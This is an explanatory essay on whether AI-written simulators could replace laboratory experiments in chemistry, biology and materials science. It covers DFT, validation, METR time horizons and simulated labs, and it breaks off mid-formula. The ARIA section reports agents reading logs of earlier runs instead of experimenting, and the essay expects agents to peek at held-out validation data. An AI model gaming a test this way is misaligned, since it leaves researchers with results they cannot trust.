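# Can AI-written simulations replace experiments in chemistry, biology and materials science?

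## Simulations, experiments and what replacing one would mean

A computer simulation is a program that calculates how a physical or biological system would behave under stated conditions. Chemists use simulations to estimate how fast a reaction goes, materials scientists use them to estimate whether a crystal will be stable, and pharmacologists use them to estimate how a drug moves through the body. In an experiment, researchers make the substance or dose the animal and measure what happens. Experiments are slow and expensive, so measured data are scarce in much of chemistry, biology and materials science.

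The hope of computing such results goes back to the first computers. The mathematician John von Neumann, an early advocate of computers in physics, pointed out that physicists were doing many difficult experiments just to establish facts that should in principle follow from theory (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computer Simulations in Science*, 2013). Simulation entered science through meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War and then spread to almost every field. For most of that time, specialists wrote the programs by hand. AI agents, which are language models that plan, write and run code and react to the results over many steps, can now do much of that work. Some people argue that simulators written this way could become accurate enough to replace many experiments. Judging that argument requires knowing what an experiment supplies that a calculation does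 not, and how wrong a calculation can be before it stops being useful.

### What an experiment supplies

In *Experiments versus models*, the historian of economics Mary Morgan (2005) argued that experiments can surprise researchers in a way that models cannot. People who build a model know what went into it. They may not foresee every consequence of its equations, but they can in principle trace any surprise back to their assumptions. An experiment can also "confound" researchers, in Morgan's term, by producing a pattern that no existing theory explains. In 1948 the economist Edward Chamberlin handed out cards with prices from a supply-and-demand model and had people in a classroom bargain as buyers and sellers. The average price was lower than the model predicted and sales were higher, and Chamberlin began to doubt that markets tend toward equilibrium at all. Simulated traders programmed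 to follow the model would have reached equilibrium, and Chamberlin would have learned nothing about whether the model was true.

Morgan traced this power to materials. Bargaining students are people making economic decisions, like those in the economy outside, whereas a model consists of mathematics, so it is easier to draw conclusions about the world from the experiment. The philosopher of science Wendy Parker disagreed. In her view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the system under study needs to resemble the target in the respects relevant to the question, and a simulation can do that too. A simulation of the solar system built on good celestial mechanics represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment could. Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, also denies that experiments have a general advantage, but makes a concession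 that is important for biology. Because nobody yet understands well how a new combination of drugs will act in the human body, tests on mice, or better on volunteers, deserve more confidence than a simulated body.

Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, argues that an experiment is generally a better way to answer a question than a simulation when the experimenter and the programmer have equal skill and background knowledge. In 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at thin gold foil and found that a few bounced almost straight back. They didn't know how positive charge was arranged inside an atom, but they could treat the atom as a black box because the gold atoms already had the right arrangement. A programmer in 1909 would have had to write some arrangement into the code, probably the evenly spread charge that most physicists then favoured,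 and the output would have followed from that guess.

On Roush's account, an experiment is better than a simulation whenever something unknown affects the result, provided that the sample and the target belong to a kind whose members share the unknown property. Gold atoms meet this condition, but human livers differ from one another, which is why a drug trial has to specify its patients. Where nothing important remains unknown, a simulation can be just as good. Roush also points out that one can have enough knowledge to simulate something without knowing it is enough, and that an experiment is an independent way to find out.

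This position seems the most useful in the debate for anyone considering replacement, because one can apply it case by case. It fits with Parker's later paper, *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation* (2020), which describes a simulation result as higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence exists. For example, a forecast of 22 °C for tomorrow stands in for the recent weather observations that forecasters fed into the program. Someone who has not seen those observations can learn from the forecast, but its value depends on existing measurements and on how reliable the system has been for that kind of question. A forecasting system may do well on tomorrow's high at Heathrow but much worse across all of Europe's major airports.

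### From electrons to whole bodies

How much remains unknown depends heavily on the size of the system being simulated. Physicists know the equations that govern atoms and molecules, which come from quantum mechanics, but the computation needed to solve them grows very fast with size. For coupled cluster, the standard high-accuracy method, it grows with roughly the seventh power of the size of the molecule, so a molecule twice as large takes about 128 times as much computation. Simulations at every larger scale leave something out so that they can handle bigger systems.

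| Level | What the program tracks | Rough size within reach |
|---|---|---|
| High-accuracy quantum chemistry | Electrons and how each affects the others | Tens of atoms |
| Density functional theory | The density of the electrons | Hundreds to a few thousand atoms |
| Learned force fields | Atoms, with forces from a neural network | Thousands to millions of atoms |
| Classical force fields | Atoms, with forces from simple formulas | Millions of atoms, sometimes far more |
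| Models of cells and bodies | Gene activity, concentrations, organs | No atoms; from a few quantities to many thousands |

*Functional and Density-Driven Errors in Density Functional Theory* (2026) describes density functional theory (DFT) as the most widely used electronic-structure method in condensed matter physics and quantum chemistry. DFT computes the energy of a molecule or solid from the density of its electrons, without following each electron's interaction with every other. The theory is exact in principle, but the exact form of one ingredient, the exchange-correlation functional, is unknown, so every calculation uses an approximation to it. The approximate functional would give a somewhat wrong energy even with the true electron density, and it also leads the program to settle on a somewhat wrong density.

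A force field leaves out the electrons and treats a molecule as a set of atoms that attract and repel one another. The program moves the atoms by Newton's laws in steps of a femtosecond or two (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). Classical force fields calculate the forces with simple formulas, while learned force fields use neural networks, usually trained on DFT results, so they tend to inherit DFT's errors. Roush discusses the example of protein folding. Simulations show folding atom by atom, in finer detail in space and time than experiments on the faster-folding proteins can, but the simulated path depends sensitively on the force field. Researchers therefore compare the simulated folding rates and energies with measured ones before they trust the intermediate shapes, which nobody can see.

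A human cell contains about a hundred trillion atoms, far more than any atomic simulation has included. Models of cells and bodies use coarser quantities, such as the activity of several thousand genes, or the glucose and insulin in a patient's blood. These models have no equation like that of quantum mechanics to start from, and many of the factors that determine the outcome are unknown. By Roush's test, experiments on cells and bodies should be the hardest to replace.

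Simulators also differ in where their content comes from. DFT starts from physical law, and a chemist can run it on a molecule that nobody has made. At the other extreme, a neural network that predicts how a cell responds to the loss of a gene may contain no biology beyond the patterns in its training data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats machine learning and simulation as distinct methods because researchers often turn to machine learning when they do not know the causal relationships. Mechanistic models with fitted parameters fall between these extremes. A physiologist knows that insulin lowers blood glucose and can write an equation for the effect, but no theory gives the rate, so it has to come from patients' data.

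The boundaries are loose. A learned force field, for instance, is a neural network, but its training data come from physical law. Still, where a model's content comes from affects how it performs in new conditions. *Machine Learning for Science*, a research roadmap that grew out of a 2022 seminar, warns that going beyond known limits can invalidate a model's assumptions, and that using only mechanism or only statistics may then give inaccurate results. It suggests combining the two. In a model of a landscape, for example, known equations describe how water evaporates, and a network learns the biology for which no equations exist.

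### Checking a simulator

Engineers distinguish between verification, validation and calibration, which are easily confused. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) defines verification as determining how accurately a program solves the equations of its mathematical model, and validation as determining how well the model represents the real world for its intended use. Calibration means fitting parameters that neither theory nor earlier measurement supplies.

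The council's example is predicting how long a bowling ball takes to fall 100 metres when the only tower available is 60 metres high. The model includes only gravity, so the time is √(2h/g), where h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If g is known only to lie between 8 and 12 metres per second squared, the 100-metre drop could take anything from 4.1 to 5.0 seconds.

- Verification means comparing the program's drop times with the formula.
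- Calibration means timing drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres, with a typical timing error of 0.1 seconds, and using them to narrow the range for g.
- Validation means predicting the drop from 60 metres, a height that played no part in the fitting, and then timing it.

The prediction for 60 metres agrees well with the measurement, but the council concludes that it is hard to quantify formally how much confidence to place in the figure for 100 metres. Air resistance hardly matters for a bowling ball at these speeds. It would matter for a basketball, and calibration could hide the problem. The fitted value of g would be too low, compensating for the air resistance left out of the model, so the predictions would match the short drops tolerably but grow less accurate as the height increased.

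Much of the evidence about scientific simulators has to be judged by which of these checks somebody has done. An AI agent can write flawless code for the wrong equations, and that code will pass verification but fail validation. Close agreement between two calculations is not validation either. *What Rate Theories Compute* (2026), a review of methods for calculating reaction rates, lists a case in which learned interaction energies gave a rate for two methyl radicals combining that was within 10% of the rate from a more computationally demanding quantum calculation. Both rates were calculated with the same rate theory, so the result is little evidence of agreement with experiment.

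The council also warns that a model can be excellent for one quantity and poor for another, so researchers can validate a simulator only for stated outputs, not in general. It adds that the distinction between interpolating among known cases and extrapolating beyond them breaks down when a problem has many parameters, because virtually any new case then lies outside the range of those already measured. A new drug molecule, for example, differs from earlier ones in many ways at once. The philosopher Eric Winsberg doubts that verification and validation can be cleanly separated, since modellers sometimes choose equations partly because the equations' flaws cancel the errors of the numerical method.

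### What one kilocalorie does

Chemists usually aim for energies within about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol) of the true value, a target they call chemical accuracy. This is demanding because the total electronic energy of a water molecule corresponds to about 48,000 kcal/mol, so the target allows an error of only one part in 48,000. However, much of the error cancels when a chemist subtracts one energy from another.

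The reason for wanting such precision is that rates and equilibria depend exponentially on energy. The equilibrium constant of a reaction, which fixes how much product there is relative to starting material once the reaction settles, is

K = exp(−ΔG/RT),

where ΔG is the free energy difference between products and starting materials, R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. A rate constant depends in the same way on the height of the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross. An error of δ in the energy therefore multiplies the predicted constant by exp(δ/RT), or divides it by that much. At room temperature, 298 kelvin, RT is about 0.592 kcal/mol. An error of 1 kcal/mol then changes the answer about 5.4-fold, 1.36 kcal/mol changes it tenfold, and 3 kcal/mol about 160-fold. A calculation can reach chemical accuracy and still predict that a reaction will take an hour when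 it takes more than five.

An error in the barrier changes the rate less at high temperatures, which can make a calculation look better than it is. *What Rate Theories Compute* includes a comparison of calculated and measured rates for hydrogen atoms pairing up on a platinum surface at 653 to 953 kelvin. The original calculation missed the measured rate by a factor of 3.9 to 6.2. If the whole discrepancy came from the barrier, the barrier would be off by 1.8 to 3.5 kcal/mol, and the same error at room temperature would throw the rate off by a factor of 20 to more than 300. An adjusted calculation gave 0.95 to 2.12 times the measured rate, but it used a barrier fitted to experiment, so the improved agreement reflects calibration rather than prediction.

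The common approximations in DFT make large errors for many gas molecules, according to *Atomistic Modeling for Electro-chemical Reactions* (2026), but these errors appear to be systematic, and researchers have ways to correct them. The size of the error is uncertain, however, for molecules that stick to surfaces, as they do in much of catalysis. Determining it would take more measured energies than current databases hold, so researchers would need to do more of these experiments before simulations could replace them.

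### Screening and substitution

A simulator can reduce the need for experiments in two ways. In screening, researchers use it to choose which experiments to run, and the final test is still physical. In substitution, they act on the simulated result without running the experiment.

A simulator must be much more accurate to replace an experiment than to screen candidates for one. Suppose a company has 10,000 candidate molecules, of which 10 would work. A simulator ranks them all, the laboratory makes and tests the top 100, and 5 of those work. The laboratory finds one working molecule per 20 tests on average, compared with one per 1,000 if it had chosen at random, so the simulator is very useful for screening even though 95 of its 100 picks failed. If the company skipped the laboratory and acted on a molecule from the same 100, it would fail 19 times out of 20. Screening also tolerates systematic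 error, because overestimating every energy by 3 kcal/mol doesn't change the ranking.

Laboratory tests catch the molecules that the simulator wrongly selected, but nobody tests the 9,900 it rejected, so the 5 good ones among them are lost without anyone noticing.

Many successes reported as replacement look more like screening, because the work still ended in experiments. Klami, Damoulas and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual laboratories*, describe drug design as already done largely in a virtual realm. This is true in one sense, but a chemist still has to make the designed molecule, and other people still have to test it in cells, animals and patients. The virtual laboratory that Klami and colleagues propose also uses physical instruments when needed. Roush's claim that experiments are superior does not cover such uses. It applies only to simulations meant to answer a definite question about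 the actual world in place of an experiment.

Simulations could in principle replace experiments. The National Research Council stresses that how accurate a model must be depends on its use. A fivefold error in a rate may be harmless to someone who only needs to know whether a compound will last a year on the shelf. But when a simulation replaces an experiment, no later measurement will catch a mistake, so someone has to test the model beforehand on measured cases that resemble the new one in the ways that matter, and show that its errors stay small enough for the decision at hand.

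## The argument for AI-written simulators, premise by premise

People who expect AI-written simulators to take over from many experiments usually make the case in a few sentences. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. A shortage of measurements holds back much of chemistry, biology and materials science.
2. Physicists already know the laws that govern atoms, so a program could in principle calculate what an experiment would show.
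3. Accurate, broadly useful simulators are missing partly because few people have had reason to do the work of building them.
4. AI agents can now do that work.
5. A few measurements are enough to check the result.

If all five premises are true, researchers could calculate much of what they now measure, and laboratory work would no longer limit the pace of discovery. Screening does not require all five, so someone can reject the last premise and still expect AI-written simulators to be very useful. The premises are also much more plausible for molecules and crystals than for cells and patients.

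### Measured data as the bottleneck

Biology fits this premise best. In *The Scientist and the Simulator*, Melissa Du describes biological laboratory data as slow, noisy, expensive and often proprietary, and says that a single experiment can take months and cost millions of dollars. Data are easier to get in other fields. Weather forecasters have decades of free, quality-checked global observations. AI models of materials learn largely from DFT calculations, which take a lot of computing time but can be run by the thousand. Materials scientists have already used these simulated data to make up for much of the shortage of experimental data, but they still need measurements to find out how wrong the simulated data are.

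But more data of the same kind might not help. By Du's figures, over 90% of drugs that work in mice fail in human trials. If an AI agent wrote a perfect simulator of a mouse, drug companies could run their mouse tests in an afternoon, but nine out of ten drugs that passed would still fail in people. Du suspects that biologists do not yet know what data they should collect.

Sometimes the necessary data already exist, but nobody has analyzed them in the right way. In *Science in the Age of Algorithms*, the economists Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) describe an algorithm they built to find weak points in a theory. It trains a neural network or similar model on data, then searches for the smallest examples where the model's predictions differ from the theory's. They applied it to expected utility theory, the standard account of how people choose between gambles. The algorithm rediscovered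 the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices where people violate the theory, and produced new examples. The search needed no new measurements, but confirming the new examples took an experiment, in which people playing for real money violated the theory about as often as in the classic ones.

### What known laws cost to compute

The equations of quantum mechanics are of little use to a chemist who cannot solve them. The computing time for CCSD(T), the version of coupled cluster that chemists usually take as their reference, grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size. If one molecule takes an hour, a molecule ten times as large takes 10⁷ hours, or about 1,100 years. Faster hardware helps little, since a computer a thousand times as fast could handle a molecule only about 2.7 times as large in the same hour.

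Better approximations help much more. Two electrons affect each other's motion mainly when they are close together, so a program can calculate this effect accurately for nearby pairs and approximate it for distant ones. The computing time for these local methods grows almost in proportion to the size of the molecule. In 2013 Christoph Riplinger, Frank Neese and colleagues used one to calculate the energy of crambin, a small protein with 644 atoms.

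Local methods typically recover about 99.9% of the correlation energy, the part of the energy that comes from electrons avoiding one another. For benzene, with 12 atoms, the correlation energy is more than 500 kcal/mol, so the missing 0.1% is about 0.5 kcal/mol. For a molecule ten times as large, it would be about 5 kcal/mol, well outside chemical accuracy. Much of this error cancels when a chemist compares two similar structures, but how much depends on the reaction. Local methods are least accurate when electrons spread through the whole system, as in metals. And a local method can at best reproduce full CCSD(T), which is itself unreliable when several arrangements of the electrons have nearly the same energy, as in many compounds of iron and other transition metals.

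Simulating long periods also takes a lot of computation. A simulation that follows atoms in steps of one femtosecond needs 10¹⁵ steps to cover a second. If each step took a thousandth of a second to compute, the run would last about 32,000 years. Chemists avoid this by calculating the height of an energy barrier and putting it into a formula for the rate, but then they have to know which barrier matters.

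#### What the hardness results rule out

These costs might only reflect the methods people have thought of so far. Some theorems suggest a deeper limit. In DFT, the lowest energy of a system of electrons is

E₀ = min over ρ of { tr(Vρ) + F[ρ] },

where ρ is the density of the electrons, V is the external field acting on them, and the first term is the energy of the density in that field. F, the universal functional, covers the electrons' motion and their repulsion from one another. It is the same for every molecule and solid, and the unknown exchange-correlation functional is part of it. Someone with a fast and exact way to calculate F could find the energy of anything.

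Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, showed that this is almost certainly impossible. Their argument uses a class of problems called QMA. A quantum computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a QMA problem, but finding the solution is probably hard even for a quantum computer. The proof goes roughly as follows:

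- Finding the lowest energy of certain grids of interacting quantum spins was already known to be as hard as any problem in QMA.
- Schuch and Verstraete encoded those grids in the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between sites and repel each other when two share a site. They did it by adjusting a separate magnetic field at every site.
- The Hubbard model follows from the ordinary equation for electrons if V has the right shape. Given F, an ordinary computer could then find its lowest energy in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of electrons.
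- A fast way to calculate F would therefore let ordinary computers solve every problem in QMA quickly, and computer scientists believe that no such shortcut exists.

So no AI, however capable, is likely to find a single efficient formula for F that works for every V, with an error that shrinks as the simulated system grows. But chemists rarely need that. Schuch and Verstraete themselves say that much lower accuracy is usually enough and that DFT works very well in practice. Real molecules also don't have a separately tuned magnetic field at each atom. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) points out that nobody had proved the same hardness for electric fields alone, and that a worst-case result "does not give any indication of the distance from the wall".

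Later work partly closed this gap. Chemistry programs describe electrons using a finite set of mathematical functions, called a basis set. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021) proves that finding the lowest energy within a given basis set is as hard as anything in QMA, even without local magnetic fields. However, the proof encodes the hard problem in a specially built basis set, and the case of a complete basis, which is the physically real one, remained open. *Quantum Chemistry in the Age of Quantum Computing* (2018), a review, finds some cause for optimism because real chemistry involves a narrower range of problems than the hardness proofs allow.

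Another reason to think the worst cases matter little for replacing experiments is that an experiment probably would not measure the lowest-energy state in those cases. A quantum computer should be able to imitate how a real material changes over time, so if even a quantum computer could not find the material's lowest-energy state in a reasonable time, the material would probably not reach it either. Window glass, for example, stays disordered for centuries although a crystal would have lower energy. So although the theorems are a good argument against a perfect universal simulator, they are a weak argument against simulators that are accurate enough for most chemistry.

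#### Laws at the wrong scale

Du's objection is more damaging because it would remain even with far more computing power. Temperature and pressure are enough to predict how a gas will behave, without tracking each of its 10²⁵ molecules. Biologists have found no similarly small set of variables for a cell. A typical human cell contains about 10 billion protein molecules, which take part in between 130,000 and 650,000 types of interaction. A change in one protein can decide whether the cell becomes cancerous, so a modeller cannot simply average over the proteins.

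Du concludes that simulators in biology will have to learn from data. Biologists have the most reason to want to replace experiments, because theirs are slow and costly, but a simulator in biology also needs the most experiments before it works. Du allows that a shortlist may still turn up, and an AI system might find it, but knowing the laws of atoms does little to make that more likely.

Mullainathan and Rambachan extend the point to chemistry. They call fields "patchwork sciences" when they lack a small set of laws at the scale where researchers measure. People in these fields keep many partial theories and rely on experience to choose among them. A doctor reads an electrocardiogram as if the heart were a simple dipole, a pair of opposite electric charges, and ignores the signal's complicated path through the tissue. A chemist predicting what a reaction will yield thinks about which atoms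 attract electrons and which bulky groups get in the way. They contrast these fields with "closed" sciences, such as mathematics, where the rules are fixed and the difficulty is working out what follows from them.

They exaggerate in saying that no chemist uses the Schrödinger equation to predict reactions. Computational chemists routinely calculate reaction barriers from approximations to it, with errors such as the fourfold to sixfold one for hydrogen on platinum. Describing the gap as "quarks versus compounds" is also misleading, because the equation as chemists use it describes electrons and nuclei, only one step below compounds. They also assert, without evidence, that a simulation of every quantum interaction in a labour market would predict no better than a well-chosen economic model.

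Still, they are right about a reaction in a real laboratory flask. Its yield depends on traces of water in the solvent, impurities in the catalyst and how well the mixture is stirred. The equation covers all of these, but only if the programmer knows about them and includes them. Roush found the same difficulty with simulating Geiger and Marsden's gold foil experiment. The known laws are a much better guide to the behavior of one molecule or a perfect crystal than to the yield of a real reaction.

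### Whether labour is what is missing

Proponents blame the lack of good simulators partly on incentives. University researchers earn much more credit for new results from a simulation than for building the simulator, and a tool that needs several people for several years is hard to fund. A company has little reason to build a simulator that covers more than its own products. Finding an approximation that works for one kind of problem is often fairly easy, but joining many of them so that they work over a wide range is tedious and rarely advances a career.

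To simulate an enzyme, chemists often join two methods, using quantum mechanics for the few dozen atoms where the reaction happens and a classical force field for the rest of the protein and the surrounding water. The boundary usually cuts through chemical bonds, so the program has to cap the cut bonds with artificial atoms. It must also count each electrical attraction once, although the two methods represent charge differently. If a water molecule drifts across the boundary, the forces on it can change abruptly. Programmers have fixes for all of these problems, and an agent could do the patient work of adapting those fixes to each new combination of methods.

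But some of the tedious work of combining approximations involves unsolved science. Two approximations that are accurate separately can give wrong results together, because errors that cancelled within each one no longer cancel. More programming will not show which approximation is causing the error. Finding out requires a measurement of the combined system or a better calculation that covers both parts.

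The history of other simulators gives the labour premise some support. Du notes that physics-based weather models extended reliable forecasts from one day to seven, and that engineers simulate every transistor on a chip before it is made. Governments and chip companies paid for decades of work to build simulators that people now rely on, but both fields also had compact equations to start from. Drug companies have had at least as strong a reason to simulate the human body, given what their trials cost, and they still have no general simulator that can stand in for a patient. Missing labour therefore plausibly explains part of the lack of simulators for materials and molecules, but much less of it for cells and bodies.

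Neural networks get around this less easily than their successes suggest. Google DeepMind's GraphCast produces a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute, where a conventional model takes hours on a supercomputer, and in 2023 it was more accurate than the leading conventional model. As Du points out, GraphCast was trained on the output of fifty years of physics-based modelling. In fields without such earlier work, somebody has to do it before a network can be trained. A more direct test of the labour premise is to have AI agents try to improve an approximation that people have already worked on for decades, such as the exchange-correlation functional.

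### AI agents as the workforce

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The paper also reports that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

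A person-year of work is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times 27 hours. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach that length in about 22 months. Agents may be able to write a large package sooner, since programmers routinely divide one into pieces that take a day or less.

These figures are more reliable for the rate of growth than for the horizon at any given time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error that large would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

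Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a much larger gap by looking at work inside the AI companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for its own research and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 18 months if the internal horizons were growing as fast as METR's, but Naam found that OpenAI's grew far more slowly between June and October. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

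Models seem to be weak at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

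Building a simulator takes both programming and judgement about what the model can safely leave out. An agent can check automatically whether its program conserves energy, gives the exact answer for a hydrogen atom or agrees with an established package. Writing programs that can be checked this way is close to the tasks on which AI models do best. But such checks can miss a bad decision about what to leave out. The National Research Council's falling-ball model, which ignores air resistance, would pass all of them, and the error would show only in an experiment, such as dropping a basketball. AI agents can therefore already do much of the work, probably including most of the programming, but the evidence that they can make the scientific judgements is much weaker.

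### How few measurements are enough

Suppose an agent has written a simulator for reaction rates, and its predictions match a laboratory's measurements for all ten reactions tested. A simulator that failed on a quarter of all reactions would still pass ten randomly chosen tests about 6% of the time. Ten successes therefore show, with the usual 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 26%. To show that it is below 1%, the laboratory would need about 300 successes and no failures. Even that result would apply only to the kinds of reactions sampled, and a chemist looking for something new will usually want to go beyond them.

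The problem gets worse when an AI agent can write and test far more versions of a simulator than human programmers usually did. If a wrong simulator has a one in ten chance of matching any given measurement by luck, it has a one in 100,000 chance of matching all five measurements in a set. An agent that tests 100,000 wrong versions will on average produce one that matches all five, and it will hand over that version. Researchers can guard against this with a held-out test, which means keeping some measurements out of both the fitting and the choice between versions. But that leaves fewer measurements for building the simulator, and the argument for AI-written simulators starts from the premise that measurements are scarce.

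Known physics reduces the number of measurements needed. A simulator that must obey conservation laws, has few adjustable parameters and agrees with CCSD(T) on small molecules has far fewer ways to match the data by accident. A handful of well-chosen measurements might therefore be enough for a simulator of simple gas reactions, but relying on so few would be reckless for a cell model with thousands of fitted parameters. The number needed also depends on the decision, since a chemist choosing which of two catalysts to try next can tolerate a failure rate that would be unacceptable for a drug dose.

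### Simulated laboratories as practice grounds

Simulators might also be useful for training AI agents. Before working in a real laboratory, an agent could practise in a simulated one, where mistakes do no harm. It could learn how to choose experiments, notice anomalies and stop at the right time. The simulator might teach these skills even if it gets details of the chemistry wrong and cannot predict real outcomes.

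Qiu, Li and Wang (2026) built such an environment in *ChemWorld*. A researcher assembles a chemical world from components such as reactions, distillation, crystallisation and electrochemistry. The agent sees the available operations, five kinds of simulated instrument and its remaining supplies, but not the laws that determine what happens. The researcher can change one hidden law and leave everything the agent sees the same, which is impossible with real chemicals. In one pair of worlds, for example, Qiu and colleagues changed the rule for how a product divides between two liquids, and the same sequence of operations then left more product in the organic layer.

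Qiu and colleagues mostly tested whether the software works, which is verification. All 52 newly generated worlds ran to completion, and replaying a recorded experiment gave exactly the same numbers. One AI agent also completed an experiment of 15 operations without an error. They say they have not validated the worlds against real chemistry or calibrated the instruments to real devices. They place transfer to physical laboratories outside the scope of the work and describe ChemWorld as a complement to them, not a substitute.

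Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) deliberately made its simulations less realistic. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each has about five invented laws unlike those on Earth, so a model that relied on textbook knowledge would reach wrong conclusions. The paper's AI system, Albert, divides the work among several copies of a language model. After an initial round of exploration, one copy proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment. These steps repeat for up to 24 hours, until Albert submits its theory.

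OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini did better in the causal world, where it found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither model found more than three of the five laws. Newer models have replaced both, and scores had risen quickly over the previous six months, so these results probably understate what agents can do now.

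The scoring was generous, as Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge. They ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run, so a model with an even chance of solving a world on any one attempt would be credited with solving it 87.5% of the time. They also didn't penalize false laws, though a false law stated confidently could waste months in a real laboratory. A model that found three laws and invented two could score as well as one that found the same three and invented none.

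Some agents also looked through the logs of earlier runs, when they could reach them, instead of doing new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha do not regard this as cheating, since old logs are useful evidence, but it ruined the test, so they had to block it. An agent asked to write a simulator is likely to look at the measurements set aside to check it, too, if it can reach them.

ARIA's other test shows how practice in a simulator could teach habits that work only there. Albert had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible alloy, using noisy measurements, and was penalized for each experiment after the first 15. When the agents could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but ran about 159 experiments per attempt, against about 35 for GPT-5.4. Which approach is better depends on the size of the penalty. The designers chose that penalty, and the appropriate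 one would be very different for a laboratory where each alloy takes a week to make.

#### Feedback from a known answer

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MOOSE-Chem3*, came closest to checking simulated feedback against real results. They studied how an agent should choose which chemical hypothesis to test next from the results so far. Running thousands of real experiments was impractical, so they built a simulator that scores a hypothesis by how closely it resembles the best answer in the published literature.

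A language model splits the known best answer into its key components, such as a particular salt or a freezing method, and gives each a weight. It then rates from 0 to 1 how well the new hypothesis matches each component's role in the chemistry. The score is the weighted sum of these ratings, or zero if any critical component is missing. Suppose the best answer has three components with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A hypothesis that matches the first fully and the second halfway but lacks the third would score 0.65, or zero if the third is critical.

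Liu and colleagues compared these scores with 124 published experimental results, divided into 30 groups by research question. The average rank correlation was 0.960, where 1 would be perfect, and the simulator ranked 26 of the 30 groups in exactly the right order, compared with 12 for an earlier similarity score. These are good results for a ranking, but each group held only three to six hypotheses. The formula also automatically gives the known best answer a perfect score, so the simulator was almost certain to rank that answer first in any group that included it. The scores themselves were typically off by 0.213 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a large error.

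Such a simulator can never replace the experiment it imitates, because it must be given the answer before it can run. It can only provide practice on problems that chemists have already solved. Used that way, it seemed to help. Liu and colleagues gave a language model 51 problems, each with 64 hypotheses, only one of them correct. When the model ranked the hypotheses from its own knowledge, it took 33 trials on average to reach the correct one, slightly more than the 32 for picking at random. Their method, which groups hypotheses by what their components do and learns from each simulated result, took 15.

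They then distorted the feedback with false peaks, flat stretches and sudden drops like those chemists meet in real research. The method needed 22 trials with the mildest distortion and 33 with the most severe, which is no better than chance. So the saving depends on how smooth the chemistry is, and the simulator assumes from the start that hypotheses closer to the best answer tend to work better. The method would not help a chemist whose real problem is as rugged as the worst of the simulated ones.

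None of these three projects trained an agent in simulation and then measured whether it did better in a real laboratory. Robotics gives some reason to hope that such training would help. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation, randomly varying friction, weights and other physical properties so that reality would look like one more variation. The hand could then manipulate a real Rubik's Cube. ChemWorld's changeable laws would allow something similar for chemistry. But the robot's programmers knew which properties to vary, whereas in a chemistry laboratory, experiments often fail because of something nobody thought of. A direct test would let one of two copies of an agent practise in simulation, then give both the same new problems in a real laboratory and count the experiments each needed.

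## AI agents that design density functionals

The exchange-correlation functional is a good test of whether accurate simulators are lacking because too little labour has gone into building them. Chemists have worked on it for more than sixty years and proposed over 200 approximations, and a computer can fit and score a new one in minutes. In 2026 three groups used AI agents to work on the problem. Groups at ByteDance and Carnegie Mellon University tried to outperform ωB97M-V, one of the most accurate functionals in common use. A group at the quantum computing company PsiQuantum tried to fix a known weakness in a functional that needs less computation.

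### What the functional has to supply

A DFT program can calculate most of a molecule's energy without the exchange-correlation functional: most of the electrons' kinetic energy, their attraction to the nuclei and the repulsion between their charge clouds. The functional supplies the rest. Exchange lowers the energy because electrons with the same spin avoid each other, and correlation lowers it further because all electrons repel one another. Exchange and correlation are small compared with the other terms, but without them the calculated chemical bonds would be much too weak.

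Nobody knows the exact functional. The contribution from one point in a molecule depends on the density everywhere else, and the hardness theorems make it unlikely that one efficient formula could cover every case. Mardirossian and Head-Gordon (2016) add in *ωB97M-V* that the exact functional would probably be too complicated for much practical use even if somebody found it.

Most approximations start from a uniform gas of electrons, whose energy physicists know accurately. At each point in the molecule, the program takes the energy of a uniform gas with the same density and multiplies it by a correction factor. ωB97M-V has three of these factors, for exchange, for correlation between electrons of the same spin and for correlation between electrons of opposite spin. The exchange factor is

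g = 0.85 + c₁w + c₂u,

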